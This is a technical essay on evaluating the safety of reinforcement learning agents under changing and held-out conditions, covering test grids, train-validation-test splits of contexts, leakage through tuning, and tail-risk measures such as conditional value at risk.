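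The Real-World RL suite sets how many episodes pass between changes to the environment, so even its most elaborate schedule gives a frozen agent a series of stationary tests. NS-Gym can change a setting at any time step within an episode. It also sets the timing and size of each change separately, so a pole can gain mass at every step while gravity changes by a random amount at every third step.

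Changing how often disturbances occur also changes how many the agent encounters. Gu and colleagues disturbed an agent's observations every 100 steps in one test and every 500 in another. Performance fell further in the first test, but the agent also encountered about five times as many disturbances. To separate the effect of frequency from the effect of number, a tester can report extra violations per disturbance alongside the overall violation rate.

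If conditions switch faster than any agent could respond, the test can still be useful, but it measures how well one cautious policy copes with a mixture of conditions rather than how well an agent adapts.

**What the agent can observe.** In NS-Gym, the agent can receive no notice of a change, a signal that something has changed, or a signal that includes the size of the change. A planning agent can also receive an up-to-date model of the environment, but never information about future changes. What the agent is given can affect its performance more than the choice of algorithm. In a pole-balancing test where the pole grew heavier at every step, the planning method Monte Carlo tree search kept the pole up for an average of 703 steps with notification and 149 without. AlphaZero, which adds neural networks to the search, lasted 204 steps with notification and 251 without.

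A comparison is hard to interpret if one method receives the true context and another has to infer it. The designer should give every method the information it would have in deployment, and can compare variants with more information separately.

### The full grid

When the stationary test uses a familiar context, the usual three conditions do not include a stationary test at unseen values. Without that test, evaluators cannot separate the effect of the new values on the unseen-condition result from the effect of encountering them during a change.

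The full grid crosses seen and unseen values with three ways of presenting them. Suppose the car trained on gradual changes between light and heavy traffic, and the designer held out very heavy traffic.

| | Fixed context | Seen pattern | Unseen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen values** | Heavy traffic throughout | Density rises gradually from light to heavy | Density jumps from light to heavy |
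| **Unseen values** | Very heavy traffic throughout | Density rises gradually to very heavy | Density jumps to very heavy |

Leave the unseen pattern aside for the moment, and suppose the car breaks its limit in these shares of time steps:

| | Fixed context | Changing, seen pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen values** | 1% | 3% |
| **Unseen values** | 4% | 12% |

The safety gap under changing conditions is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. In fixed traffic, the new values add 4 − 1 = 3 points, which is the effect of novelty alone. The other six points appear only when novelty and change occur together:

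$$(12 - 3) - (4 - 1) = 6 .$$

A second car might have rates of 1%, 3% and 12% in the usual three conditions, but 10% in fixed unseen traffic. Its safety gap is also nine points, so the usual test cannot distinguish it from the first car. But here novelty alone accounts for all nine points, and combining novelty with change adds nothing. The second car's designers should probably train it on denser traffic, while the first car's designers should look at what happens just after a change.

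Suppose the context changes every 100 steps. Under the detection-lag formula, a lag of 10 steps with a 21% violation rate during the lag would give the observed 3% with seen values. If both stayed the same with unseen values, the overall rate would be 5.7%. A lag of 20 steps with a 44% violation rate would give 12%. Other combinations also fit, so the tester would have to measure the lag directly.

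The six percentage points attributed to the combination depend on measuring effects by subtraction. In this example, new values quadruple the violation rate both in fixed traffic, from 1% to 4%, and in changing traffic, from 3% to 12%. Measured as a ratio, novelty has the same effect in both cases, and the combination has no extra effect. Percentage points are the better measure of harm because they translate directly into numbers of violations, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism. Publishing all four rates lets readers do both calculations.

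The comparison is also misleading if the changing test spends more time in difficult traffic than the fixed tests do. Suppose the car violates its limit in 0% of steps in fixed light traffic and 2% in fixed heavy traffic. With equal time in each, the average is 1%. A changing test that spends 90% of its time in heavy traffic would give 1.8% even if the changes themselves caused no violations. The tester should therefore run a fixed test at each value and weight the results by the time the changing test spends there.

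The last column of the grid separates the effect of new patterns from the effect of new values. If the car violates its limit in 3% of steps when traffic density changes gradually and in 5% when it jumps between familiar values, the unfamiliar pattern adds two percentage points. A designer who skips this condition and changes the values and the pattern together will wrongly attribute those two points to the new traffic densities.

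In NS-Gym's single-change tests, the new value arrives after the first time step and then stays. The agent spends nearly the whole episode at that value, so in the grid these tests are much closer to a fixed unseen context. Keplinger and colleagues present them as an environment that changes once, which is formally correct. A test of the response to change should let the agent settle first, then make the switch at a moment when a late response would be dangerous.

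### Choosing which values to hold out

In addition to interpolation and extrapolation, Kirk and colleagues describe a third kind of split, which uses unseen combinations of seen values. In their example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, while friction of 0.2 is extrapolation at any gravity.

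A new combination of familiar settings can increase the risk of collision more than the individual values suggest. Halving either friction or gravity doubles a car's braking distance, and halving both quadruples it. An agent that has trained with each halved value, but never both together, has never needed more than twice the ordinary distance to stop. It must therefore extrapolate to a longer braking distance, even though friction and gravity are both within their training ranges.

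On a motorway, traffic and road surface can also interact. The car may have trained in heavy traffic on dry roads and in light traffic on wet ones, but not in heavy traffic on wet roads. A wet road calls for a longer gap, which is hard to find in heavy traffic. The designer should therefore work out the stopping distances and available gaps for each held-out combination, as well as checking that each setting lies within its training range.

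Kirk and colleagues also suggest a rough order of difficulty. Interpolation along a numerical scale is probably easiest, such as a traffic density between two that the merging car has already met. Next are new combinations that involve categories, such as lorries on a road where the car has met only cars. Extrapolation along a numerical scale, such as to a density above the training range, is harder, and a category absent from training, such as the car's first tram, is hardest. Difficulty also increases as more settings fall outside their training ranges, and decreases if training covered a wider range of the setting in question.

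The order is only a guide to performance in general. A value between two familiar ones can be hard for a detector to recognise, as in the earlier example of drivers who refuse to yield 40% of the time.

Some environments don't allow such splits. If a single random seed generates a whole level, the designer can hold out seeds but not a specific condition such as narrow lanes. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some details at random but let the researcher control the important settings.

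Patterns of change can be split in the same ways. If the traffic changed every 100 to 300 steps during training, but never at intervals near 200, then testing at 200 is interpolation and testing at 20 is extrapolation. A test can also combine an interval and a jump size that each appeared in training, but never together. Reporting these splits separately helps, because an average over easy interpolation and hard extrapolation depends mostly on how many tests of each kind the designer included.

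### From the chessboard to the edge

An unseen value may still be very similar to values the agent saw in training. Moeini and colleagues make this point about "dark room" tasks, in which an agent searches a grid for a goal it can't see. Earlier researchers kept test goals separate from training goals but scattered both over the whole map. If the training goals were the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals were the white ones, no test goal would have appeared in training, but each would be next to training goals, so an agent could reach it by blending routes it already knows.

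The argument is strongest for goals, because the route to a white square is nearly the same as the route to its neighbour. It is weaker for obstacles, because a path one square to the left of a familiar path may hit an obstacle. Even a chessboard split can therefore reveal unsafe behaviour, though passing it is weak evidence of safety under conditions further from the seen ones.

Moeini and colleagues wanted extrapolation, so they put training goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map and test ones mostly near the edge. The agent starts in the centre. If $d$ is a square's distance from the centre, the probability of placing an object there is proportional to

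$$e^{-\alpha d} \ \text{in training} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{\alpha d} \ \text{in testing} .$$

A larger $\alpha$ separates the two sets more. The paper proves that their overlap vanishes as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but the experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. With this value on the 9 × 9 grid, the formula puts about 63% of training draws and 16% of test draws within three squares of the centre, and the two distributions share about 51% of their probability.

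However, the paper's proof squares the distance, which reduces the overlap for a single draw to below 0.1%. How far the test extrapolates therefore depends on whether the experiments also squared the distance. A hard boundary, with no training objects beyond a certain distance and no test objects within it, would avoid the problem.

The agent in this study, SCARED, keeps its network parameters fixed during the test but reads a record of its earlier steps, including those from previous episodes. The "context" in the paper's title is this record, not the environment's settings. The record makes SCARED an adapting agent, and in the grid task the record can cover 50 episodes of up to 30 steps each. The grid might hold 25 hidden obstacles, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on one, so it learns where they are mainly by hitting them.

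SCARED learns across many layouts before the test. Its training objective subtracts a penalty from the reward, but only for episodes that exceed the budget:

$$\sum_k R_k - \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\ J_k - \delta) ,$$

where $R_k$ is the expected reward in episode $k$. The weight $\lambda$ responds to the worst episode instead of the average. With the costs from the earlier example (30, 10, 5, 3 and 2) and a budget of 10, an update based on the average would leave the weight unchanged. SCARED's rule would raise it, because the first episode is 20 over budget.

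Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED on the grid, on two simulated robots that had to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles, and on two running robots with held-out target speeds. In every environment its reward rose and its cost fell as it gained experience, and it did better overall than the alternatives. When the user raised the cost budget, it took more risks and earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. On the grid, the test budgets (1 to 10) fell within the training range (1 to 15), so the test measured interpolation across budgets.

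One alternative, safe algorithm distillation, trains a network to imitate the learning histories of other safe agents. It was competitive on the grid but adapted more slowly. With the goal-seeking robots, its reward improved but its cost did not fall. In the running tasks, SafeMeta, which updates its parameters during the test, earned more reward than another parameter-updating method but did not reduce its violations.

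The running tasks were meant to test the easier kind of generalisation. They varied a speed multiplier between 0.5 and 1.0 in steps of 0.05 and held out some of the values for testing, so most test speeds were close to training speeds. Yet safe algorithm distillation failed on the running task with Ant, a four-legged robot, where its cost rose and its reward fell over successive episodes. The type of split evidently isn't the only thing that makes a test hard, although the robots and tasks differ too much for a clean comparison.

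Each layout and target speed stayed fixed while the agent adapted, so the whole study belongs in the grid's stationary unseen condition. It gives reasonable evidence that SCARED adapts more safely than its competitors to an unfamiliar but unchanging environment. It doesn't show what would happen if the obstacles moved after 25 episodes, when half of the agent's record would describe a layout that no longer existed. Because it compares methods in held-out environments, it also doesn't measure a safety gap.

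### Reference agents and matched difficulty

Moving obstacles to the edge also changes how hard the task is. The agent starts in a clearer area, but its goal is further away and more likely to have obstacles around it. Some layouts may have no safe solution. If an agent can move only up, down, left and right, and obstacles fill both squares next to a goal in the corner, every route to that goal passes through at least one obstacle, so a violation there is not evidence of how well the agent generalises.

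A reference agent that receives the true context can show whether a safe policy exists. On a small grid, it can be an ordinary route-finding program with a map of the obstacles. For the merging car, it could be an agent trained in the held-out traffic that receives the traffic density and the other drivers' aggressiveness at every step. The reference agent should receive the current context but not future changes, unless the tested agent also receives a forecast.

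The reference agent must also complete the task, because a car that waits forever on the slip road would show only that waiting is safe. A designer might require the agent to complete at least 90% of merges. If it does so safely, a safe policy exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out because the agent may have been trained badly.

The existence of a safe policy for an informed agent doesn't mean that an uninformed one could have found it. An agent in the dark room can't avoid an obstacle that it has no way to detect. It is therefore worth adding a second reference agent, one that also trained in the held-out conditions but has to infer the context like the agent under test. Suppose the three agents produce these rates in changing, unseen traffic:

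| Agent | Trained in this traffic? | Receives the true context? | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reference | Yes | Yes | 1.5% |
| Uninformed reference | Yes | No | 5% |
| Agent under test | No | No | 12% |

About 1.5 points remain even with full information. Having to infer the context adds 3.5 points, and unfamiliarity adds the other 7. Better sensors might remove some of the 3.5 points, and broader training might remove some of the 7. These estimates assume that all three agents had comparable networks and amounts of training.

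Keplinger and colleagues describe a related ideal, which is to compare a policy's reward after a change with that of the best policy for the new environment. The best policy is usually unknown, so NS-Gym offers two substitutes. One measures how much reward a set of policies that work well in the old environment gains or loses in the new one. This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't separate how difficult the new environment is from how unfamiliar it is, because all of those policies learned in the old environment.

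The other substitute is the largest difference between the old and new transition probabilities. It needs no policy, but it ignores the direction of the change. In NS-Gym's frozen-lake task, an agent crosses slippery ice and at first moves in its intended direction 70% of the time. Changes to 60% and 80% are equally large by this measure, but one version of the planning method PAMCTS reached the goal in about 30% of episodes after the first change and 74% after the second. For a safety test, the violation rate of a competent reference agent is a more useful measure of difficulty.

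The designer can use the violation rate of an informed reference agent to choose seen and unseen conditions of similar difficulty. If the agent violates its limit in 1% of steps at a density of 25 and also at 35, the two densities are reasonably matched. Matching won't always be possible, particularly in extrapolation, where the unseen conditions may matter because they are harder. In that case, the designer should report the reference agent's violation rates beside the results.

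For interpolation there is a neater solution, which is to train two agents and swap the split. Let car A train on set 1 and car B on set 2, and test both on both sets. Suppose set 2 is three points harder for everyone and unfamiliarity adds four points:

| | Tested on set 1 | Tested on set 2 | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car A** (trained on set 1) | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| **Car B** (trained on set 2) | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

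The average of the two gaps, four points, is the effect of unfamiliarity, because the difference in difficulty inflates one gap and shrinks the other by the same amount. Averaging works when the two sets are interchangeable, like alternate traffic densities, but not for extrapolation, where swapping the sets means training on the extremes and testing in the middle, which is a different kind of split.

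The designer should finish designing the stationary, seen and unseen conditions before testing the main agent, since adjusting the held-out conditions after seeing the agent's results would be tuning on them.

### The same changes for every method

When changes are random, one method may encounter more of them than another. With a lag of 10 steps and a violation rate of 20% during the lag, each change adds about two violations. If one car encounters eight changes and another three, the first will have about ten more violations on average, purely by chance.

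Every method should be tested on the same full list of changes, generated in advance with the time and new value of each. The list should have its own random number stream, separate from those used by the agents and the rest of the simulation. If they all share one stream, a single extra draw by one agent will alter every later change.

Even with identical lists, some methods may meet more changes than others. Suppose traffic becomes aggressive at step 20 of each merge. A reckless car that finishes in 15 steps never meets the change, while a cautious one that takes 30 steps always does, so the reckless car may look safer. The designer could instead trigger the change when a car reaches a certain point on the slip road, so that every car meets it at the same stage. Either way, the tester should report how many changes each method met.

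Steady drift creates a similar problem, because an agent that survives longer faces harder conditions. In NS-Gym's pole-balancing test, the pole's mass starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 at every step. With notification, the DDQN agent lasted about 101 steps on average, when the mass was about 10. The best PAMCTS version lasted about 1,392 steps, when the mass was about 139. In a safety test, a violation rate averaged over all steps could easily make the better agent look worse. The tester could cap the drift or compare the agents only over steps that both reached.

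An adversary that chooses each disturbance in response to the agent can't follow a fixed list, so two agents that behave differently will receive different disturbances. Gu and colleagues include such adversaries, and in one version a large language model sees the current state and reward and then alters what the agent observes. The tester can hold constant the adversary's method, the size of the disturbances it may choose and how often it may act. Such a test supports a claim about resistance to that adversary, and its violation rate shouldn't be averaged with rates from ordinary traffic.

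## Keeping the held-out conditions held out

A test condition can stop being unseen even if the agent never trains in it. Designers may choose the agent's settings by looking at test results, or adjust its shield or detector to suit the test. The agent then has a lower violation rate in the test than it would in new conditions. Most of these leaks are easy to prevent before training but hard to repair afterwards.

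### Tuning on the test contexts

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which designers choose by training several agents and comparing them. Designers also choose a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved during training, because an agent can become less safe as training continues. If they make either choice by comparing violation rates in the test contexts, they will favour an agent that happens to suit those contexts.

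In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how well tuned settings carry over to new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run, when the task stays the same. One task was Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and a lower score is better. A search tool, DEHB, found settings that scored about 71 on the tuning seed but averaged 341 on ten new seeds. With five tuning seeds, it scored 79 on those seeds and 465 on new ones. Random search with three tuning seeds did far better on new seeds, scoring 99 compared with 88 in tuning, so the drop in performance depends heavily on the search method. These scores measure reward rather than safety, and some varied widely between repeats.

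A drop of this kind on fresh contexts is the usual sign of a leak. *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026) checks for such a drop when testing a controller of computer memory. It tunes the controller on two seeds, then runs the chosen settings once on eight others. Its main claim applies only if the results on the two sets of seeds agree to within one or two percentage points. For a safety test, the fresh contexts should be as difficult as the ones used for tuning.

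New seeds alone do not make a condition unseen. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) describes tuning with four seeds and rerunning the chosen settings with ten new ones, so lucky tuning seeds do not inflate the results. But on one benchmark the settings were tuned on each task separately, and on another they were tuned on two of the five tasks in each group and results were reported for all five. This is common practice when comparing rewards, but in a safety test the tuned tasks would no longer count as unseen. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning on one set of games and evaluating on another, and notes that researchers do this less often than they used to.

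### Reusing one test set

Tuning on the test can also happen over months of development. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the merging car, each of which violates its limit in 5% of merges. The team tests each version on 200 merges and keeps the one with the fewest violations. If the results are independent, that version's measured rate will average about 2.4% by chance alone. Its expected rate on 200 new merges is still 5%.

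Testing each version on more merges would reduce this error. It would not help if the team had also gradually adapted the car to the particular contexts in the test set, because the extra merges would use those same contexts.

The best recent evidence on the size of the problem comes from supervised learning, and it is fairly reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers. In each run they tried 30 configurations, then compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing configurations on the test set gave a detectable advantage after about three configurations on most benchmarks, and after about 13 on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. But the advantage was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods did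 equally well in 48% of runs, nearly always because both led to the same configuration. The ranking of models barely changed. They conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign if everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly.

This conclusion only partly applies to a held-out safety test. In the study, the validation and test examples came from the same pool, so tuning on the test set could exploit only chance differences between the two samples. The contexts in an extrapolation test, however, differ systematically from those in training. A designer who tunes on them may learn, for example, that very heavy traffic calls for earlier braking, which is information the agent was not supposed to have.

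Rankings are also more robust than thresholds to tuning on the test. If tuning lowers every car's measured violation rate by two points, the safest car still comes first, but a car with a true rate of 6% appears to meet a 5% limit.

### Leaks through the safety layer

Designers sometimes hold out contexts from the agent but use them to tune other parts of the system, such as a shield. Suppose an insulin agent's shield has a threshold equal to the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL plus a margin that covers 95% of its forecast errors. The required margin is 8 mg/dL for the validation patients and 15 mg/dL for the test patients. A designer who sets the threshold at 85 instead of 78 because of the test patients has fitted the shield to them, even if the agent has never encountered them.

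A threshold that coincides with the edge of the test range is a warning sign. For example, if the slipperiest road in the test has a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the shield requires a gap of exactly the stopping distance at 0.3, the designer should explain where that number came from. It may come from an innocent source, such as a road-safety standard written before the test. Otherwise, the designer should set the threshold using training and validation contexts and record why they chose it.

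A detector leaks if it reads the true context from the simulator, as the one in Tomashevskiy's adaptive-constraints experiments does. Signs of a leak are zero detection lag and performance that doesn't drop when the sensors get noisier. A tester can check directly by changing the simulator's label for the other drivers from "patient" to "aggressive" without changing their behavior. A car that relies on its sensors will not react. To prevent the leak, the test program should use the true context only for the informed reference agent and for scoring.

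A context predictor leaks information about the held-out conditions if designers fit it to the test sequences. Suppose there are four contexts, and none of the 200 training transitions out of fog led to aggressive traffic. A predictor that adds one to every count gives the change from fog to aggressive traffic a probability of $1/204$, or about 0.5%. If the designers also include 50 transitions out of fog from the test, 30 of them to aggressive traffic, the probability rises to $31/254$, or about 12%. The tester can therefore check for leaks before the test starts by looking up the probabilities the predictor gives to held-out changes. They should be no higher than the predictor gives to any change it has never seen. An adapting predictor may update its counts during the test, but only after each change has happened.

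### When training covers the test

Designers often vary the training conditions widely so that the agent will cope with new ones. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) note in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that one aim of such randomisation is to make training complex enough to include the test tasks. This may well be the best way to make a car safe. But if training densities run from 5 to 50 vehicles per kilometre, a test at 30 to 45 is no longer unseen, and designers who want an unseen condition have to choose a different one.

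Training can also include held-out conditions by accident. Suppose traffic density starts at 20 and randomly goes up or down by 1 at each of 100 updates. It will exceed 30 at some point in about 27% of runs, even if the designer thinks of training as "around 20". A cap on the density prevents this. The training program should also record the contexts that actually occurred, because the configuration file may not show how far a random walk went.

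A related problem arises when the agent could have reached the test situation during training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents in a small maze of four rooms from 40 starting situations and built two test sets. One changed only the agent's position and direction, so an agent could have reached every test start by exploring during training. The other also changed the layout of the rooms, so an agent could not have reached those starts. More exploration during training improved reward on both. For the merging car, a new starting position in familiar traffic is like the first test set, because the context is the same even though the exact start may be new.

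### A procedure with three sets of contexts

The remedy for all these leaks is to use separate contexts for training, validation and the final test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for network control and says that the held-out material should include whole scenarios, such as link failures and high-load days, as well as random seeds. Eimer and colleagues give a similar recipe for tuning and add that every method in a comparison should have the same tuning budget. For a safety test, the steps are:

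1. Before training, list the contexts and patterns of change. Treat near-copies, such as road friction of 0.70 and 0.71, as one context.
2. Assign each context to training, validation or test, and give each set its own random seeds. Save the list where nobody can quietly edit it, and make the training program reject test contexts.
3. Train only on the training contexts, and check the record of what occurred against the list.
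4. Use the validation contexts to choose hyperparameters, checkpoints, shield thresholds and detector settings.
5. Fix the agent, its safety layer, the violation limit and the number of test episodes.
6. Run the final test once and report the result.
7. If anybody changes the agent because of that result, move those test contexts to the validation set and find new ones for the next test.

*TANDEM* (2026), which compares methods for controlling several agents at once, uses a simple split by seed. Seeds from 301 upwards generate about 12,000 training worlds, validation seeds start at 100, and all reported results come from seeds 201 to 300. Every method trains in the same worlds. The split guarantees that the test worlds are new, but not that they include new kinds of condition, so a safety test would also need to separate the contexts.

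The last step of the procedure is the one designers will be most tempted to skip, and a log makes skipping it visible:

| Date | Agent | Contexts used | Purpose | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Version 1.0 | All 12 test contexts | Final test | Designers made the car brake earlier |
| 17 March | Version 1.1 | The same 12 | Repeat test | Nothing |

Only the March 3 result comes from unseen conditions. The log should include abandoned runs and any time someone watched a recording of a test merge, because a designer can learn from those too. Without a log, outsiders may be unable to tell whether designers held a condition out, which is the problem with two published driving studies.

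New test contexts may be hard to find. A simulator can generate more densities between two familiar ones, but there may be only one realistic kind of black ice. It makes sense to save the rarest conditions for the last test before deployment.

### Splitting 60 contexts

Suppose the designer has five traffic densities, four types of driver and three road surfaces, which makes 60 contexts. The car can attempt 50 merges in each, for a total of 3,000.

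A careless split would shuffle the 3,000 merges and put 60% in the training set, 20% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. Each context would then supply about 30 training merges, 10 validation merges and 10 test merges. No test merge would be identical to a training merge, but every test context would have appeared in training.

Suppose the car learns habits that suit particular contexts, so that it violates its limit in 2% of merges in contexts it has trained in and 10% of merges in others. With the shuffled split, the test violation rate is 2%, so the safety gap appears to be zero. That 2% is a fair estimate for more merges in the same 60 contexts, but in a new context the car would violate its limit in about 10% of merges. If the designer instead assigns whole contexts to each set, with 36 for training, 12 for validation and 12 for the test, the test violation rate is 10% and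 the measured gap is eight percentage points.

The shuffled split would also mislead the designer during validation. Say car A has violation rates of 1% in familiar contexts and 15% in new ones, while car B has 2% and 6%. The designer would choose car A after validating on shuffled merges, even though car B is safer in new contexts. Reserving whole contexts for validation would lead the designer to choose car B.

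If the designer picks the 36 training contexts at random, every density, driver type and surface will almost certainly appear in training somewhere. The test will therefore consist of new combinations of familiar values. To test extrapolation to denser traffic, the designer can split by density:

| Set | Density (vehicles per km) | Number of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10, 20 and 30 | 36 |
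| Validation | 40 | 12 |
| Test | 50 | 12 |

The validation contexts now lie outside the training range too, so the designer can choose settings that help with extrapolation without using the test contexts. However, the car never trains at a density of 40, and training at that density might have made it safer.

Tests with changing conditions need the same care, because one sequence can include several contexts. A validation sequence should contain no test contexts. If the test holds out patterns of change, the designer should put each whole sequence in either training or the test. For example, if somebody cuts a long traffic recording into 200-step windows that start every 50 steps, neighbouring windows share 75% of their steps. Shuffling the windows before splitting them would put overlapping windows in both training and the test.

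### Rules for agents that adapt during the test

An adapting agent is supposed to learn from the test conditions. It may use its own experience there, in the order it occurs, because it would have the same experience in deployment. But its designers must not try several versions in those conditions and report the best one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on using simulators as a stand-in for deployment, identifies two ways such tuning exploits a simulator. The designer can reset the environment for each new configuration and can discard every trial except the last. The second is more serious for safety. If a team tries 20 configurations in the test conditions and each causes 15 violations, reporting only the chosen one leaves out 285 of the 300 violations that would have happened on a real road.

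Designers could tune on only the first part of a long run. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a game in which the agent catches falling balls while two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The run lasted 10 million steps, and they chose settings using only the first 100,000 steps, which included ten swaps. The agent's performance collapsed afterwards. In another test, they tuned a simulated four-legged robot on the first 1% of a run, when its task was to walk. Halfway through, the task changed to running, and the robot learned almost nothing after that.

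One reason may be that short tuning periods favour fast learning. In the ball game, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate ten times higher than tuning on the whole run did. The changes cannot fully explain the collapse, because the same algorithm also collapsed in a pole-balancing task where nothing changed.

In a later paper, *Position* (2025), the same group reports that all the algorithms did equally well when designers could tune over the whole run. With limited tuning, algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones. These experiments measured reward, but tuning on the full sequence of changes can likewise hide the differences that a safety test should find. The tuning period should include some changes, preferably in validation contexts, and leave others for the test.

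**Observations and updates.** The test plan should list what the agent receives, especially any safety costs, and which parts of the agent may change. The SCARED agent from Moeini and colleagues takes as input the cost it may still incur in the current episode, which the user sets to the full budget at the start. To update that figure, a deployed car would need a sensor that detects near-misses. If the real sensor would miss a third of them, the simulated one should too, although the tester should still count them all.

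If the agent keeps its memory through 12 held-out contexts, it reaches the last one with experience of the other 11. That is a reasonable test of a car that will keep learning for years. To measure how safe the agent is when it first meets each context, the tester should restore it to its state at the end of training before each one. The reset must include everything that changes, such as network parameters, stored history, the predictor's counts and the weight on safety costs. To check the reset, the tester can run one context at the start and again at the end with the same random seeds. The results should match if the reset is complete.

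**Order of contexts.** When memory carries over, a car may handle ice better after rain than after dry roads. With four contexts, A to D, there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough for a balanced test:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the runs, each context appears once in every position and directly follows every other context exactly once. Each run should start with a fresh copy of the trained agent. If deployment has a natural order, such as autumn before winter, the tester should also run that order and report the results separately.

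**Violations from the first step.** Researchers often leave out an initial warm-up period to measure how an agent performs once it has settled. In a safety test, this removes the most dangerous part. Suppose a car violates its limit in 15% of the first 100 steps in a new context and 1% of the next 900. That is 24 violations in 1,000 steps, a rate of 2.4%. Leaving out the first 100 steps omits 15 of those violations and lowers the measured rate to 1%.

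Other drivers would be exposed to all 24, so the tester should count violations from the first step in each context. The tester can report the settled rate separately, along with how long the car took to recover. If the deployed car would have a warm-up on a closed track, the test can include one without counting its violations. The track must be one that would be available in deployment. The tester should state in the plan how long the car spends there and which conditions it meets, because ice, for example, is no longer an unseen condition if the car practises on it before the test.

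## Measuring safety when conditions change

A tester who has kept the test conditions unseen still has to decide what to measure. Two cars with the same violation rate can differ greatly in how bad their worst merges are and how quickly they recover when traffic changes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) notes that standard evaluations report the mean cost per episode, which measures neither.

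### Measures for the whole test

Suppose a car attempts 100 merges of 40 steps each, with ten merges in each of ten contexts. It never breaks its following-distance limit in nine of the contexts, but in the tenth it follows too closely for eight steps of every merge. The budget $d$ is one violating step per merge.

In the table, $C_i$ is the number of violating steps in merge $i$, $T_i$ is the length of that merge, and $n$ is the number of merges. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

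| Measure | Formula | This car | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | $\sum_i C_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | 2% | Whether a few merges account for most violations |
| Violations per episode | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0]$ | 10% | How long each violation lasts |
| Mean cumulative cost | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i$ | 0.8 steps | How unevenly the cost falls |
| Share of episodes over budget | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | 10% | How far over budget they go |
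| Worst-context rate | $\max_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the rate per step in context $k$ | 20% | How common that context is |
| Conditional value at risk | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{(i)}$, with merges sorted from costliest to cheapest and $m = \alpha n$ | 8 steps | Which contexts the bad merges come from |

Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, here the worst tenth. The car's average cost over all merges is within its budget, but its average cost over the worst tenth is eight times the budget.

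Papers define "violation rate" differently. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode if it contains any violation, while *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts it only if its total cost exceeds the budget. A merge with one violating step would count under the first definition but not the second. The second paper also reports the average excess among episodes that go over budget. For this car, that average is seven steps.

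Another weakness of rates per step is that safe waiting lowers them. A car with two violating steps in a 40-step merge has a rate of 5%. If it first waits safely on the slip road for 60 steps, its rate falls to 2%, although the merge is no safer and the number of violating steps per merge is still two.

### How averages hide dangerous contexts

Suppose a car has to violate its limit in at most 1% of steps. In nine of ten equally common contexts its rate is 0.1%, and in the tenth it is 9%. The average is

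$$\frac{9 \times 0.1\% + 9\%}{10} = 0.99\% .$$

The car passes on its average violation rate, even though its rate in the tenth context is 9%, nine times the limit. The average correctly predicts the total number of violations if deployment has the same mix of contexts as the test. But for someone whose daily route always includes the tenth context, the relevant rate is 9%.

The tester should therefore publish the rate in every context, or at least the worst one. The worst measured rate tends to overstate the true worst rate, because chance as well as bad driving can make a context look worst. If a car's true rate of violating its limit is 1% of merges in each of ten contexts, and the tester runs 200 merges per context, the worst measured rate will average about 2.2%. With 60 contexts, the average over the worst six is a steadier measure than the single worst.

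Averages over episodes hide bad episodes in the same way. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol for a collection of offline benchmarks, which counts a policy as safe if its cost divided by the limit averages at most 1. It runs 20 episodes for each of three trained agents, so 19 low-cost episodes can offset a disastrous one.

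Tetteh and Fleming measured cost in the worst episodes, which such averages hide. They tested five standard safe learning algorithms on simulated robots that have to reach goals without entering hazards. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average, so a conventional evaluation would have revealed the problem. The exception was constrained policy optimization, which had a mean cost of 19 on one task, within the budget, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. Each agent's worst-tenth figure is an average of only ten episodes, though, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes would usually not appear in 100.

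**Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones.** A running total of cost minus budget allows cheap episodes to pay for expensive ones. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes this cancelling total from a "hard" one that ignores unused budget. If $J_k$ is the expected cost of episode $k$, the two are

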